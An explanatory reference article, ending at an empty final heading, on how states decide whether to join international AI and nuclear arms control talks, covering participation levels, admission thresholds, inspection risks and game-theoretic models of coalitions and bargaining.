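# How states decide whether to join international talks on AI, and who is let in

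## What joining international talks involves

In November 2026 the presidents of China, Russia and the United States agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Their joint statement laid out no steps towards limits on arsenals, and China was taking part in nuclear diplomacy without having accepted any such limits.

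Governments have discussed artificial intelligence for years in United Nations bodies and smaller groups, and since 2023 at a series of summits. Many have signed declarations about it. Joining these talks can involve different levels of commitment. A government can send a delegation without signing anything, sign a declaration without changing anything at home, or accept a legal limit without accepting inspectors. How far it goes depends partly on how its own capacity compares with that of other states, what it fears a first step will lead to, and whether it is invited.

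### Four levels of participation

Attending is the lowest level of involvement. A state sends officials to listen and talk. This places almost no limits on what the state can do, and it reveals only the information that the delegates choose to share. The main risk is to the state's reputation. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, applies political science research on bargaining between adversaries to arms control, and argues that a government that looks too eager to negotiate may convince the other side that it will make concessions elsewhere to get a deal. A state can also stop attending whenever it likes. China held consultations on arms control with the United States in November 2023 and then suspended them, citing American arms sales to Taiwan.

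A state that endorses a declaration takes on no legal obligation and reveals no secrets, but critics can quote the text against its government. This can be a small burden. The statement of November 2026 repeated a formula of Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev from 1985, that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". As the Arms Control Association notes, the five nuclear powers recognised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty had affirmed the same words in January 2022, shortly before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The invasion did not violate the formula, but affirming it did not prevent Russia from making nuclear threats within the year. Most of what states have agreed about AI seems to be of this kind. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, describes the international commitments on AI as soft law, meaning undertakings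 without legal force.

A state that accepts a binding limit gives up some freedom of action and usually has to declare what it holds. Backing out would also damage its reputation more, because a breach would now break the law. How much a state gives up depends on where the limit is set. New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010 and which expired in February 2026, allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026). The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility*, a think-tank commentary on the November meeting, cites the arms-control scholar Jeffrey Lewis as saying that China would be unlikely to exceed 700 deployed missiles and bombers even if it loaded every launcher it has. A cap at that number would restrict China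 little today but would remove its option of building past it later.

States sometimes refuse binding duties even when those duties limit no weapons. China gave the United States and other countries advance notice of two ballistic missile tests into the Pacific, in 2024 and 2026, but it has rebuffed calls to commit to new agreements on such notice. It seems to object to owing this duty to the United States, or to what might follow from such an agreement. It can hardly object to giving notice, or to legal duties as such, because it already has a notification agreement with Russia.

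Accepting inspection is the highest level, and it mainly requires a state to reveal information. New START let each side carry out up to 18 inspections a year at the other's strategic nuclear facilities. A state that admits inspectors also loses some freedom to move and hide things, and if it later shuts them out, others will read the refusal as a sign of cheating. Limits can remain in force without inspection. The pandemic stopped on-site inspections under New START in 2020 and the war in Ukraine disrupted them further, so both governments relied largely on their own intelligence while the treaty was still in force. States give up less when they accept a limit without inspection, but a limit without formal verification could become unstable, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations commentary.

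### Who sets the thresholds

A state's joining threshold is the set of conditions that it alone decides, openly or not, for entering talks or accepting an obligation. China's threshold for nuclear disarmament talks is unusually public. Lianhe Zaobao's *中国回应无核化* (2026) reports that on 16 October 2026 foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said Chinese nuclear forces were not remotely on the scale of the American and Russian ones, and that asking China to join such talks at this stage was unfair, unreasonable and impossible. China's traditional condition is that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first.

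Even a publicly stated condition can be hard to interpret. Kang writes in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* that China still insists on that condition, but the Arms Control Association points out that Xi Jinping's statement for the November meeting left it out. The omission may mean that China has relaxed the condition slightly, or only that Xi was being polite to his guests. Politeness seems the safer guess, with the ministry's refusal only a month old.

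The admission threshold is the test convenors use to decide whom to invite, and a state that wants to come does not control it. At the early AI summits, which began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, the host government drew up the list. In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, a policy memo from Oxford, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) proposed replacing the host's discretion with written criteria for a core group that would negotiate on advanced AI. The suggested criteria include national AI capabilities, jurisdiction over the companies that develop the best systems, concentration of expert talent, and existing or forthcoming regulatory frameworks. Applying these criteria, they arrived at a possible list of fifteen states and the European Union. Other countries would join a separate track on AI in the public interest, invited by the host or a committee of core members. They also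 advised concentrating political declarations on the core track, so a country outside it could attend the summit but have little say in the most important text.

An entry-into-force threshold is the number or list of states that must ratify a treaty before it binds anyone. Negotiators write it into the treaty. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 names 44 states that must all ratify, so any one of them can become a hold-out, a state whose absence prevents the treaty from taking effect for everyone else.

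These thresholds affect one another. Several governments set up safety institutes to test AI systems, and these institutes formed a network. At the time of the Oxford memo, the network had members from nine countries, including the United States, Britain, Japan and Kenya, as well as the European Union's AI Office. China was not a member. Velasco and colleagues warn that if the summits relied heavily on this network, China and others outside it might feel excluded and disengage. The network's admission test would then have raised the threshold for joining the summits. Admitting everyone also has a drawback, according to the memo, because a large and varied group finds it harder to agree.

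### Relative capacity, in warheads and in AI

China's argument about nuclear talks rests on relative capacity, meaning what a state has or can do compared with the other parties. Warhead counts are rough but usable for this comparison. Reuters' *Trump says nuclear arms limits with China, Russia will be very hard* cites Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists estimates of about 410 Chinese warheads in 2023 and about 3,708 American ones. Kang gives more than 600 for China and more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia. These figures differ partly because of growth and partly because some counts include retired warheads awaiting dismantling. Which country ranks first also depends on the measure, since Russia has the larger stockpile but the United States has more warheads deployed. China trails both on all these counts, and none of the parties disputes that.

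A state that expects to close a gap has a reason to avoid lock-in, an agreement that fixes a present inequality in place. In nuclear weapons, for example, the Pentagon expects China to pass 1,000 warheads by 2030, and Donald Trump told reporters that China would catch up within ten years (Tang, 2026, *China's nuclear buildup is 'hot and heavy,' Trump says*).

AI has no countable unit like the warhead in nuclear talks. The talks that concern states most are about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. As the technology advances, a system that counts as frontier AI one year may not count the next. The Oxford memo uses a slightly wider term, "advanced AI", which also includes specialised systems that match or exceed the most powerful ones available. Few states are home to a developer of such systems, because training one takes very large numbers of specialised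 chips, the electricity to run them, a great deal of money, and engineers with experience that is still scarce. Companies in the United States and China do most of this training.

Who comes next is much less clear, and Velasco and colleagues concede that deciding which countries count as "AI-leading" is not straightforward. At least five yardsticks are in play, and they can rank the same states differently:

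- Computing power is the total that a country can use for training and running models. A country may host large data centres that foreign companies own and control.
- Chips can mean designing them, manufacturing them, or making the machines that manufacture them. Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced chips and is missing from the memo's list. The Netherlands, home of the main supplier of the machines, is on it.
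- Models are the most visible measure, though a lead can shrink within months, and anyone can copy a model once its developer releases the files.
- Talent moves. A country can train excellent researchers and lose them to companies abroad.
- Deployment, the actual use of AI across an economy or an army, may run well ahead of a country's ability to build the systems, or well behind it.

Unlike warheads, which governments own, most frontier models and the data centres behind them belong to private companies, which is presumably why the memo lists jurisdiction over developers as a separate criterion. The same chip can also train a model and later do ordinary commercial work, so counting chips does not show what a state is doing with them.

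This leaves more room for argument than the nuclear case does, because a government that prefers to stay out can cite a measure on which it trails, and a convenor who wants it to join can cite one on which it leads.

### Fear of entanglement

Relative capacity does not explain everything. China refused a binding duty to give notice of missile tests, even though the duty would not have required it to give up any missiles. Part of the explanation may be fear of entanglement, a state's worry that joining talks will draw it into limits, inspections or other states' disputes that it would refuse if asked directly.

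One form of the fear is that talks will lead to limits, and it has some basis in what advocates write. The European Council on Foreign Relations commentary recommends starting small, with notice of missile launches and a crisis-communication centre in China, and describes a cap on missiles and bombers as a far more ambitious step for the future. An official in Beijing could read this as a reason not to take the first step. The same worry may apply to AI, where Velasco and colleagues think that too much formality in the summit series could deter countries that feel overly constrained by its rules.

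Another form of this fear is exposure through inspection. Weisiger describes the technical problem of arms control as proving compliance without becoming more vulnerable to espionage, and adds that this is harder for relatively small forces. A state with thousands of warheads can show an inspector a few sites and keep enough hidden to deter an attack, but a state with a small force may not be able to. This fear should therefore be strongest on the weaker side, which already has reasons to stay away. In AI, the exposed secrets would be partly commercial, such as how a company trains its models, and partly military.

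States may also fear being drawn into disputes that are not on the agenda. Weisiger writes that American officials would not want to secure arms control by giving Russia something that helps it win in Ukraine, while some in Moscow would rather save arms control as a bargaining chip for negotiations over Ukraine. Europeans worry that Washington will make concessions at Ukraine's expense to get Russia's cooperation, which could harm them even if they have no seat at the talks.

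Fear of entanglement is easily confused with fear of entrapment, an older idea in the study of alliances. *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (Snyder, 1984) analysed the tension between fears of entrapment and of abandonment, concepts that Snyder credited to an earlier book by Michael Mandelbaum. *Navigating the Twin Risks in Alliance Security Dilemma* (Peh, Park and Paik, 2026) defines entrapment as involvement in an ally's conflict in which a state has only a partial interest or none. Japan in the late 1950s, for example, feared that the American bases on its soil would pull it into a conflict with the Soviet Union or China. Abandonment is the opposite danger, that the ally leaves or withholds support. Reducing either risk increases the other, because a state that backs its ally firmly may embolden it, while one that keeps its distance may lose the ally.

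Entrapment is the danger that a friend will draw a state into somebody else's war. Entanglement involves the other parties to a negotiation, who may well be adversaries, and the danger is that the state ends up with an obligation, a loss of secrecy or an unwanted bargain. In a note, Snyder compares entrapment with what can happen when a state conciliates an opponent, who takes the overture for weakness and pushes harder on present and future issues. This is similar to the fear that joining talks will gradually lead to accepting limits. Abandonment also has a rough counterpart, since a state that stays away from AI talks may find that others have written the rules without it.

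### What kinds of evidence there are

Outsiders rarely see a government decide whether to join, so most of the evidence is indirect. Researchers use formal models to work out what a state would do given certain preferences, but they have to assume those preferences. Snyder, for example, calls internal politics important but leaves it out to keep his theory simple and save space. In laboratory games, researchers can observe real choices and change one rule at a time, but volunteers who risk a few dollars are poor stand-ins for governments that risk their security.

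Case histories involve real governments and real stakes, but there are few of them, and each has many causes. Weisiger argues that it took the Cuban Missile Crisis to drive home the threat of nuclear war, yet finds it far from obvious that the Able Archer scare of 1983, when a military exercise looked to the other side like preparation for an attack, had much influence on openness to arms control. Treaty statistics cover many more cases, but only those in which negotiators finished a text, so they leave out talks that nobody agreed to enter.

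The record of AI talks is the most direct evidence, but also the most limited. The summits on advanced AI began only in 2023, and Natorski observes that only a few states take part actively and continuously in the most significant forums on AI governance. Most of the commitments are not legally binding, so a signature shows that a government was willing to endorse a text but is little evidence of whether it would accept limits or inspections.

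Official explanations fill some of the gaps, but they may be pretexts. When China suspended its arms control consultations with the United States, it blamed arms sales to Taiwan. It had also objected for years to nuclear arms control with Washington, arguing that its own arsenal was smaller, and the talks had reportedly made little progress. Any of these could have been the real reason, and a government that had already decided to leave would have had good cause to name the one that let it blame the other side.

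## Models of why states join or refuse arms control

A simple model can show whether the small size of China's arsenal would be a good reason for it to stay out of nuclear arms control, whatever its real reason is.

### A weaker state that expects to catch up

The model below is an illustration made for this reference. Two states divide something they both want, such as influence over a region, and each gets a share that matches its strength. The weaker state's share is s. If the two keep competing, it expects its share to rise to s' after T periods and stay there. Competing lowers its payoff by k in every period, in the same units as the shares, so k = 0.05 means a loss equal to 5% of everything in dispute. The state values a gain next period at only d times the same gain now, where d, the discount factor, is between 0 and 1.

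Suppose the stronger side proposes a freeze at today's strengths. If the weaker state accepts, it gets s in every period for ever, and the discounted sum of that is

s / (1 − d)

If it refuses, it gets s for T periods and s' afterwards, and pays k throughout. The extra share, s' − s, arrives only after T periods, so it counts for d^T times what it would count for today. Competing is therefore worth

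[s + d^T (s' − s) − k] / (1 − d)

The first amount is larger than the second when

k > d^T (s' − s)

So the state accepts the freeze only if competing costs it more per period than the discounted gain from catching up.

As a rough example, 600 Chinese warheads against 5,000 American ones give s = 600/5,600, or about 0.107. With s' = 0.30 and d = 0.9, k must exceed 0.59 × 0.193, or about 0.114, if the weaker state expects to reach 0.30 in five periods, but only about 0.040 if it expects to need fifteen. A state with costs of k = 0.08 would refuse in the first case and accept in the second, even though its present position is the same in both, because it gives up more by joining when it expects to catch up soon.

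These numbers are not an estimate for China, because a state with a tenth of the warheads does not get a tenth of the influence, and the values of s' and d are arbitrary. The result also assumes that k continues forever. If k ended once the state had caught up, the threshold would rise to d^T (s' − s) / (1 − d^T), which is about 0.278 for five periods and 0.050 for fifteen.

For AI, T is probably the hardest quantity to estimate. A government that thinks it can match the leading models within a year or two has a strong reason to refuse a freeze. That reason is weaker if the government expects a shortage of advanced chips to hold it back for a decade. The cost k is also uncertain, because it should include the risk of disaster as well as the money. Weisiger counts the danger of an avoidable crisis or war among the costs of failing to agree, and thinks that leaders of the great powers have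 not taken those costs seriously enough to be open to arms control. In the model, a campaigner who persuades a government that unrestrained AI development is dangerous raises that government's k.

### The leader's side, and unequal deals

A leading state that expects its share to fall from 1 − s now to 1 − s' should favor a freeze. If competing costs it K per period, a freeze saves it K and protects the share it would have lost, so it gains K + d^T (s' − s) in every period.

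A leading state that expects the other side's share to shrink from s to a smaller r accepts a freeze only if K > d^T (s − r). It is also more likely to refuse when the prize is large, because the costs are then small by comparison. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, a paper from an American think tank, start from the premise that AI could significantly amplify a state's power. A government that believes this and expects to extend its lead has little reason to accept a freeze.

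A freeze at today's ratio is only one possible deal. The two sides could instead agree to give the weaker state a fixed share x from now on. The leader could let it build up to a higher level, or compensate it with trade or technology. The weaker state accepts if x is more than s + d^T (s' − s) − k, and the leader accepts if x is less than s + d^T (s' − s) + K. Some x satisfies both whenever competition has any cost. With the five-period numbers and costs of 0.05 on each side, any share between about 0.171 and 0.271 would leave both better off than competing.

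Fear of being locked into an inferior position can explain why a weaker state rejects a freeze, but not why it rejects every deal. In *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, Egel and Vaynman (2021) question the common belief that states want arms control only when they are at rough parity, and urge the United States to explore deals with asymmetric terms. Vaynman seems less sure in *Dual Use Deception*, where Vaynman and Volpe (2023) allow that those who call parity essential "may well be right" and give China's reluctance as the example.

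Disagreement about the future could prevent an unequal deal. If the weaker state expects to reach 0.30 in five periods and the leader expects no change, the weaker state will ask for at least 0.171 and the leader will offer at most 0.157. This may be a serious problem in AI, where forecasts differ so much. A deal also requires each side to believe the other will keep its word. The weaker state might build in secret, or the leader might stop paying once its rival had fallen too far behind to object.

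### Inspections that reveal too much

The political scientists Coe and Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) that the usual explanation for the lack of arms control, fear of cheating, is incomplete. A state can prove that it is not arming by allowing inspections, which cost very little compared with an arms race. A full explanation must also show why states so often refuse them.

Their answer is that inspections reveal more than whether a state is complying. A visit to confirm that a base holds no banned weapons may also show how to attack the base. Sometimes no level of monitoring can prove compliance without also endangering the inspected state.

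In their formal model, state A does the monitoring and state B may arm. In each period, A either takes a costly action against B, such as war, sanctions or building more weapons, or offers B a division of whatever they dispute. B chooses whether to open itself to monitoring and whether to accept the offer. B then secretly decides whether to pay for an attempt to arm, which may fail. A may detect a failed attempt, and is more likely to if B is open to monitoring.

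Without a deal, B arms and stays closed. In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman point out that B stays closed to protect itself in case of conflict, not to hide its arming, which A expects anyway. On this account, a state that turns inspectors away may have nothing illegal to hide.

With a deal, A makes more generous offers for as long as it has not caught B arming. If A relies only on its own spies and satellites, B will comply when

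d [λ + τ(1 − λ)] S ≥ dλG − c

Here c is the cost of one attempt to arm, λ is the chance it succeeds, and τ is the chance A detects a failed attempt. G is how much better off B would be if it succeeded than if it were caught and punished. S is what the two sides save by avoiding the arms race, which is also the most A can offer as a reward. The left-hand side is what B risks losing, and the right-hand side is the temptation to cheat.

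The need for monitoring can grow quickly as G rises. As an invented example, suppose d = 0.9, λ = 0.1, c = 0.05 and S, the amount B would otherwise expect to spend on trying to arm, is 0.26. If G equals one period's worth of everything in dispute, A needs an 8% chance of detecting each failed attempt. If G is twice as large, A needs about 50%, and if it is three times as large, about 92%.

When A's own intelligence falls short, B can fill the gap by admitting inspectors. If inspectors learned only whether B was arming, the two sides could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat and even if monitoring was imperfect. But inspectors usually learn more, and if A learns too much, it will prefer exploiting that knowledge to keeping the deal. The need for monitoring therefore sets a minimum level of openness, and the risk of exploitation sets a maximum. If the minimum is above the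 maximum, there is no deal, even though both sides would be better off with one.

Coe and Vaynman test this argument on three periods. The first is Iraq between the 1991 Gulf War and the American invasion of 2003. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, yet it went on obstructing inspectors. The most contested sites were Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of the service that guarded him and had concealed the weapons programmes. The United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons.

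Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build and was hard to hide, so governments could check on one another without inspections. They could not check on conscripts or aircraft factories this way. Inspections had worked in defeated Germany, but Britain would not accept them for itself. Its stocks of war material had run down, and ministers worried that the French would discover the "bareness of the cupboard" and stop believing in Britain's promise to defend France.

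The Cold War provides the third test. The superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but reached agreement in the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) in 1972, after satellites had made it easier to count missiles. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 dealt with mobile missiles, which satellites could miss. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it could not accept these on its own territory, and the final treaty had narrower inspections. For one missile factory, the Americans devised a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

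The theory fits all of these cases, and the Iraqi one is especially persuasive because Iraq had so little left to hide. Coe and Vaynman add that the arms races in these settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. But these are still only three settings, which they chose for their variety. The danger of an inspection is also hard to measure without relying on what governments believed, and beliefs can change faster than arsenals. Before the INF Treaty, for example, Soviet leaders decided that their generals were mostly protecting themselves from embarrassment. Egel and Vaynman mention that the early Soviet leadership also kept secrets because it feared that openness would make its own citizens doubt the system. The most openness a state will accept may therefore depend as much on who governs it as on what it has to protect.

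### Telling military from civilian uses

Vaynman and Volpe ask which technologies make this conflict between transparency and security worse. They start from the fact that nearly all military technology has civilian uses, and look at two features. The first is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, judging by a technology's physical characteristics, how states develop and deploy it, and how quickly they could convert it. The second is integration, meaning how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors have to look more closely when the uses are hard to tell apart, and a close look exposes more secrets when the technology is widely used.

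They examined 24 weapons technologies. Some of these changed over time, which gave 29 episodes to compare.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to tell from civilian** | Long-range missiles since 1970: the superpowers agreed limits | Warships, aircraft, artillery: deals that rely on intelligence or restricted inspections |
| **Military use hard to tell from civilian** | Nuclear technology: deals with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons, satellites since 1970: almost no deals |

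Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right corner the "dead zone". It contains five episodes and only one agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which had serious verification problems. Talks on anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and the Soviet negotiators wanted to put the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that a comprehensive ban was impossible to verify, and that the disclosures needed to attempt verification could create an unacceptable risk.

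The evidence is thinner than the table suggests. Sixteen of the 29 episodes fall in the top right corner, and only two in the top left, where the prospects should be best. Explanations also differ on why the superpowers could limit missiles in 1972 but not in 1964. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe say better satellites had little to do with it and point to changes in the missiles themselves. By the late 1960s military missiles sat in hardened silos while civilian rockets still stood on launch pads, so American analysts could tell them apart.

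If satellites made missile agreements possible, better ways of detecting violations might one day do the same for AI. But if those agreements depended on missiles being easy to distinguish from civilian technology, negotiators might have to wait until military and civilian AI no longer resemble each other, which may never happen.

Vaynman and Volpe are pessimistic about arms control for AI. They expect military systems to look like civilian ones and differ only in their code, if at all, and they expect both armies and businesses to use AI for almost everything. Verifying a limit would then require deep access that states would be unwilling to give. They suggest that states might do better to restrict behaviour and watch for its effects, though nobody could then respond to a violation until the damage was done.

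Their forecast is an extrapolation, since AI is not among the 24 technologies and their rules exclude components such as microprocessors. It also concerns limits on military uses of AI. An agreement on frontier AI could instead cap the computing power that anyone may use to train a model for any purpose, so inspectors would not have to tell military from civilian training. Coe and Vaynman consider a similar idea for the interwar years, a ban on making any motor vehicle, which would have been easier to monitor than a limit on armoured forces but very costly to the civilian economy. A cap on all AI training would likewise be easier to monitor than a limit on military uses, but costly to the civilian economy.

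### Checking chips or checking models

Inspectors could count and watch the chips that train AI systems, or they could examine the systems themselves. Coe and Vaynman's nuclear example suggests that chips may be the safer target. They compare a ban on producing the material for bombs with a ban on turning that material into weapons. A few large plants produce the material slowly. Turning it into a weapon is a small job that a state could do quickly at many military bases, so inspectors would need much more access to rule it out.

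Like those plants, large data centres are big, use a great deal of electricity and take time to build. A finished model is a set of files that a developer can copy and move. An inspector can count chips without seeing those files or learning how the developer trained them, so checks on chips might well reveal less than checks on models.

But to find out whether a forbidden training run was under way, an inspector would need more than a chip count, perhaps records of the work or readings from the hardware, and each addition might expose other information. Data centres also hold many secrets unrelated to AI limits, since a single site may serve banks, hospitals and a defence ministry. Neither of these theories has been tested on chip inspections, so it is unknown whether such checks would require more openness than a government would accept.

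A device like the INF sensor, which revealed only one fact, might help, as might an independent inspectorate that reported only whether a state was complying. Both sides would have to trust the inspectorate to keep their secrets, and the CIA's penetration of the UN inspection teams in Iraq gives them a reason not to.

Coe and Vaynman's theory also implies that inspections should be less risky for countries where private companies own the sites and a free press already reports much of what inspectors would find than for countries where the government and army control the sites. During the Cold War, the United States believed that its openness left it at a disadvantage, so it pressed for inspections, which the Soviet Union resisted. The United States and China might divide the same way over AI, although American companies may also resist inspections because they hold the country's most valuable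 AI secrets. Vaynman and Volpe report that chemical companies, worried about their trade secrets, pressed for limits on inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993.

Coe and Vaynman argue that a cap of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a total ban, because a few hidden weapons change the balance less when both sides already have many. For the same reason, an AI agreement that let everyone keep powerful systems up to a cap might be easier to verify than a ban. That would not hold if a system slightly above the cap gave its owner a decisive advantage, and nobody knows whether one would.

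### A long future and hard bargaining

States that could verify a deal may still disagree about which deal to make. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, divides cooperation into two phases. States first bargain over the terms, and then each has to resist the temptation to break them. Earlier theorists had argued that states cooperate more easily when they expect to deal with each other for a long time, because a state that cheats then has more to lose. Fearon agrees that a long future makes a deal easier to enforce, but finds that it can also make the deal harder to reach, because states have more reason to hold out for better terms when those terms will last.

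A calculation, again with invented numbers, shows both effects. Suppose that cheating brings a single gain and then ends cooperation for good. A state with d = 0.9 will not cheat for a gain worth less than nine periods of cooperation, and with d = 0.99 the threshold rises to 99 periods. Now suppose that there are two possible deals, one worth 20% more to the state in every period. The state with d = 0.9 would accept less than two periods of deadlock to get the better deal, while the state with d = 0.99 would accept eighteen. If its rival is equally patient and prefers the other deal, they could waste a lot of time in deadlock.

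Fearon finds support for this in trade and arms control negotiations, and suggests that it may help explain the costly standoffs common in international politics. It would also explain some behaviour that looks like a lack of interest. Weisiger suggests that the more American officials stress the importance of their hotline with Beijing, the more useful it becomes for China to show resolve by not answering. He thinks pressure from other states and international organisations could help a little, because neither rival would then have to be the one to ask for talks.

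Fearon's argument implies that governments will bargain hardest over an AI agreement that they expect to settle who leads for decades. A short agreement with a date for renegotiation would give them less to fight over, but a state would also lose less by breaking it. The strength of both effects is uncertain because AI changes so fast that governments may not expect any terms to last. From the outside, a state holding out for better terms also looks much like one that wants no agreement.

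### When agreements happen anyway

In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman (2026) counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, which makes them only somewhat more common than wars between states. She argues that political upheaval inside a country (a new leader, a reshuffled cabinet or public unrest) makes agreements more likely, because it leaves other states unsure what that country wants.

Greater uncertainty about how other states will behave can lead to arms control agreements in two ways. First, states that already expect one another to show restraint may not bother with a treaty, but if one of them becomes less predictable, the others may want a formal agreement with some light reporting as a hedge. Second, enemies who are sure the other side would cheat do not sign agreements, but upheaval can make them less sure. A government that was 90% certain its rival would cheat might now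 put the chance at 60% and decide that an agreement with intrusive inspections is worth the risk.

Vaynman thinks that each side's doubts about the other probably helped to produce the INF Treaty. In September 1987, Reagan's advisers met him in a Miami hotel room and argued over whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate. In Moscow, Gorbachev's advisers had been writing memos about Reagan's falling popularity and the Republican losses in the 1986 elections. Vaynman's earlier work with Coe credits better-designed inspections and a new Soviet view of secrecy. Both explanations could be right. The doubts may have made each side willing to try, and the inspections may have made it safe to sign, but one treaty cannot show how much each contributed.

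If Vaynman is right, a change of leadership in Washington or Beijing could create an opening for an AI agreement even if nobody knew whether the new leader was more cooperative than the last. Rivals would still want intrusive inspections, which may be the hardest part of an AI agreement to accept. Friendly governments that had become less sure of one another could settle for exchanging reports, which would reveal much less.

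## Models and experiments on how many states must join

An arms control deal between two rivals needs both of them. A deal among more states may work without all of them, and each government can hope to benefit while others make the sacrifices. How many must join then depends on how much more a state gains by joining than by staying out, and on what the others would do if it stayed out.

### The smallest group that gains by itself

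*Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (Schelling, 1973) begins with ice hockey players who went without helmets because the others did. One player admitted this was foolish and said nobody would mind if the league made helmets compulsory.

Schelling's general version has any number of people in identical positions, who each choose whether to restrain themselves. Each does better unrestrained, whatever the others choose, but gains whenever someone else shows restraint. He uses k for the smallest number who, by restraining themselves, would be better off than if nobody did, even if everyone else carried on as before. Those outside the group do better still, and the members may resent them.

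In an invented example, ten equal states could each limit some dangerous activity. A state that accepts the limit loses 3.5 units and gives each of the ten, itself included, a benefit of 1 unit. A state that acted alone would lose 3.5 units and gain 1. If s states accept the limit, each of them has a net gain of s − 3.5 and each outsider gains s.

| States that accept the limit | Gain to each of them | Gain to each outsider | Total gain |
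|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.5 | 3 | 19.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 26 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 5 | 32.5 |
| 9 | 5.5 | 9 | 58.5 |
| 10 | 6.5 | none outside | 65 |

Three states would lose by cooperating and four would gain, so k is 4.

The outsiders in this example do no harm beyond failing to help, so k would still be 4 if there were a hundred states. Schelling compares such cases to a lighthouse, which is worth building once enough shipowners share the cost, however many others use the light for free. Whaling is different, because if enough ships hunt without limit, the rest gain nothing by holding back. Schelling also describes a harbour that clogs when more than 40 vessels use it. If 90 of 100 owners agree to operate only a third of the time, they have 30 vessels out at once, and the other ten bring the total to 40. With 120 owners, all of them would have to take part.

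AI agreements could be of either type. A few governments could pay for safety research that everyone uses, and it would not matter much who else contributed. But a limit on training dangerous systems would be more like the whaling case if a single outsider could build a system that harmed everybody.

### A treaty that nobody can enforce

A treaty may not last even if its members would gain by cooperating. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) starts from the fact that no third party can enforce such agreements, so members must find it in their own interest to stay.

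In a simplified version of his reasoning, the questions are whether a member of the four-member treaty would gain by leaving and whether an outsider would gain by joining. If one of the four left, the other three would each lose 0.5 by keeping the limit, so they would drop it, and the state that left would get nothing instead of 0.5. An outsider that joined as a fifth member would get 1.5, but it already gets 4 outside. Larger treaties shrink for the same reason. If one of five members left, the other four would keep the limit, and the state that left would get 4 instead of 1.5.

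The stable treaty therefore has four members and produces a total gain of 26, compared with 65 if all ten states joined. Having no treaty is also stable, because a state that accepted the limit alone would lose 2.5.

The shortfall grows with the number of states. With a hundred states, the stable treaty would still have four members, and it would achieve a total gain of 386 out of a possible 9,650, or 4%. This fits Barrett's conclusion that self-enforcing agreements can do little when many countries share a resource. A higher cost makes the treaty larger but no more useful. With ten states and a cost of 9.5, all ten would have to join, and each would gain only 0.5. The number of signatories can therefore be a poor guide to what a treaty achieves.

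Schelling also considers what happens if states outside the first treaty form a group of their own. If four states had already committed themselves, four of the remaining six could do the same. Each of those four would raise its gain from 4 to 4.5, and the total gain for all ten states would reach 52. But if the first group had seven members, the other three would be too few to gain by cooperating. He concludes that a coalition can be too large, because it may leave outsiders with no reason to form another. Two clubs, perhaps each around a rival power, could sometimes restrain more states than a single club.

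### Making every state decisive

The treaty could also include a clause under which it binds no state until all ten have ratified, a strict form of the thresholds in many real treaties. If nine have ratified, the tenth gains 6.5 by joining them and nothing by refusing. If fewer than nine others have ratified, a state loses nothing by ratifying, because the treaty does not take effect. So no state can lose by ratifying, and none can free-ride, because any refusal keeps the treaty from taking effect.

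Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice, in *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties*, ask why countries that would like to free-ride agree to bind themselves with a minimum participation clause. In their model, the countries choose the minimum themselves, and the result is a treaty that only some of them join and that the clause keeps stable. The ten-state example suggests one reason to accept a high minimum. A state that does not yet know whether it will join can expect to gain an average of 2.6 from a treaty with four members and 5.2 from one with eight.

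The threat to do nothing if one state refuses may not be credible. Suppose nine states have ratified and the tenth holds out. The nine could rewrite the clause and go ahead, which would give each of them 5.5 instead of nothing. The hold-out would get 9, more than the 6.5 it would have had as a member. If the only other possibility is that the treaty fails completely, a state does better by holding out when it thinks the chance of the others going ahead is above about 72%. If it instead expects the talks to collapse into a four-member treaty, it should ratify, because holding out would get it at most 4.

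Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009), in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, also question whether players in their model who care only about their own payoffs can credibly commit to rejecting anything short of full membership, since those willing to join would gain by going ahead without the rest. The problem could be worse in AI. The more dangerous governments believe unrestrained development is, the more risk they would see in waiting for the last state to ratify, and a state holding out would know this.

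Members could also penalise states that stay out. In the example, any penalty above 2.5 would make joining better once at least four others had joined. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argues that a climate treaty must enforce participation as well as compliance. Trade restrictions could do this, but he warns that strong ones may lack credibility and legitimacy. He recommends splitting the problem into separate but linked agreements on individual gases.

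### When a few states hold most of the capacity

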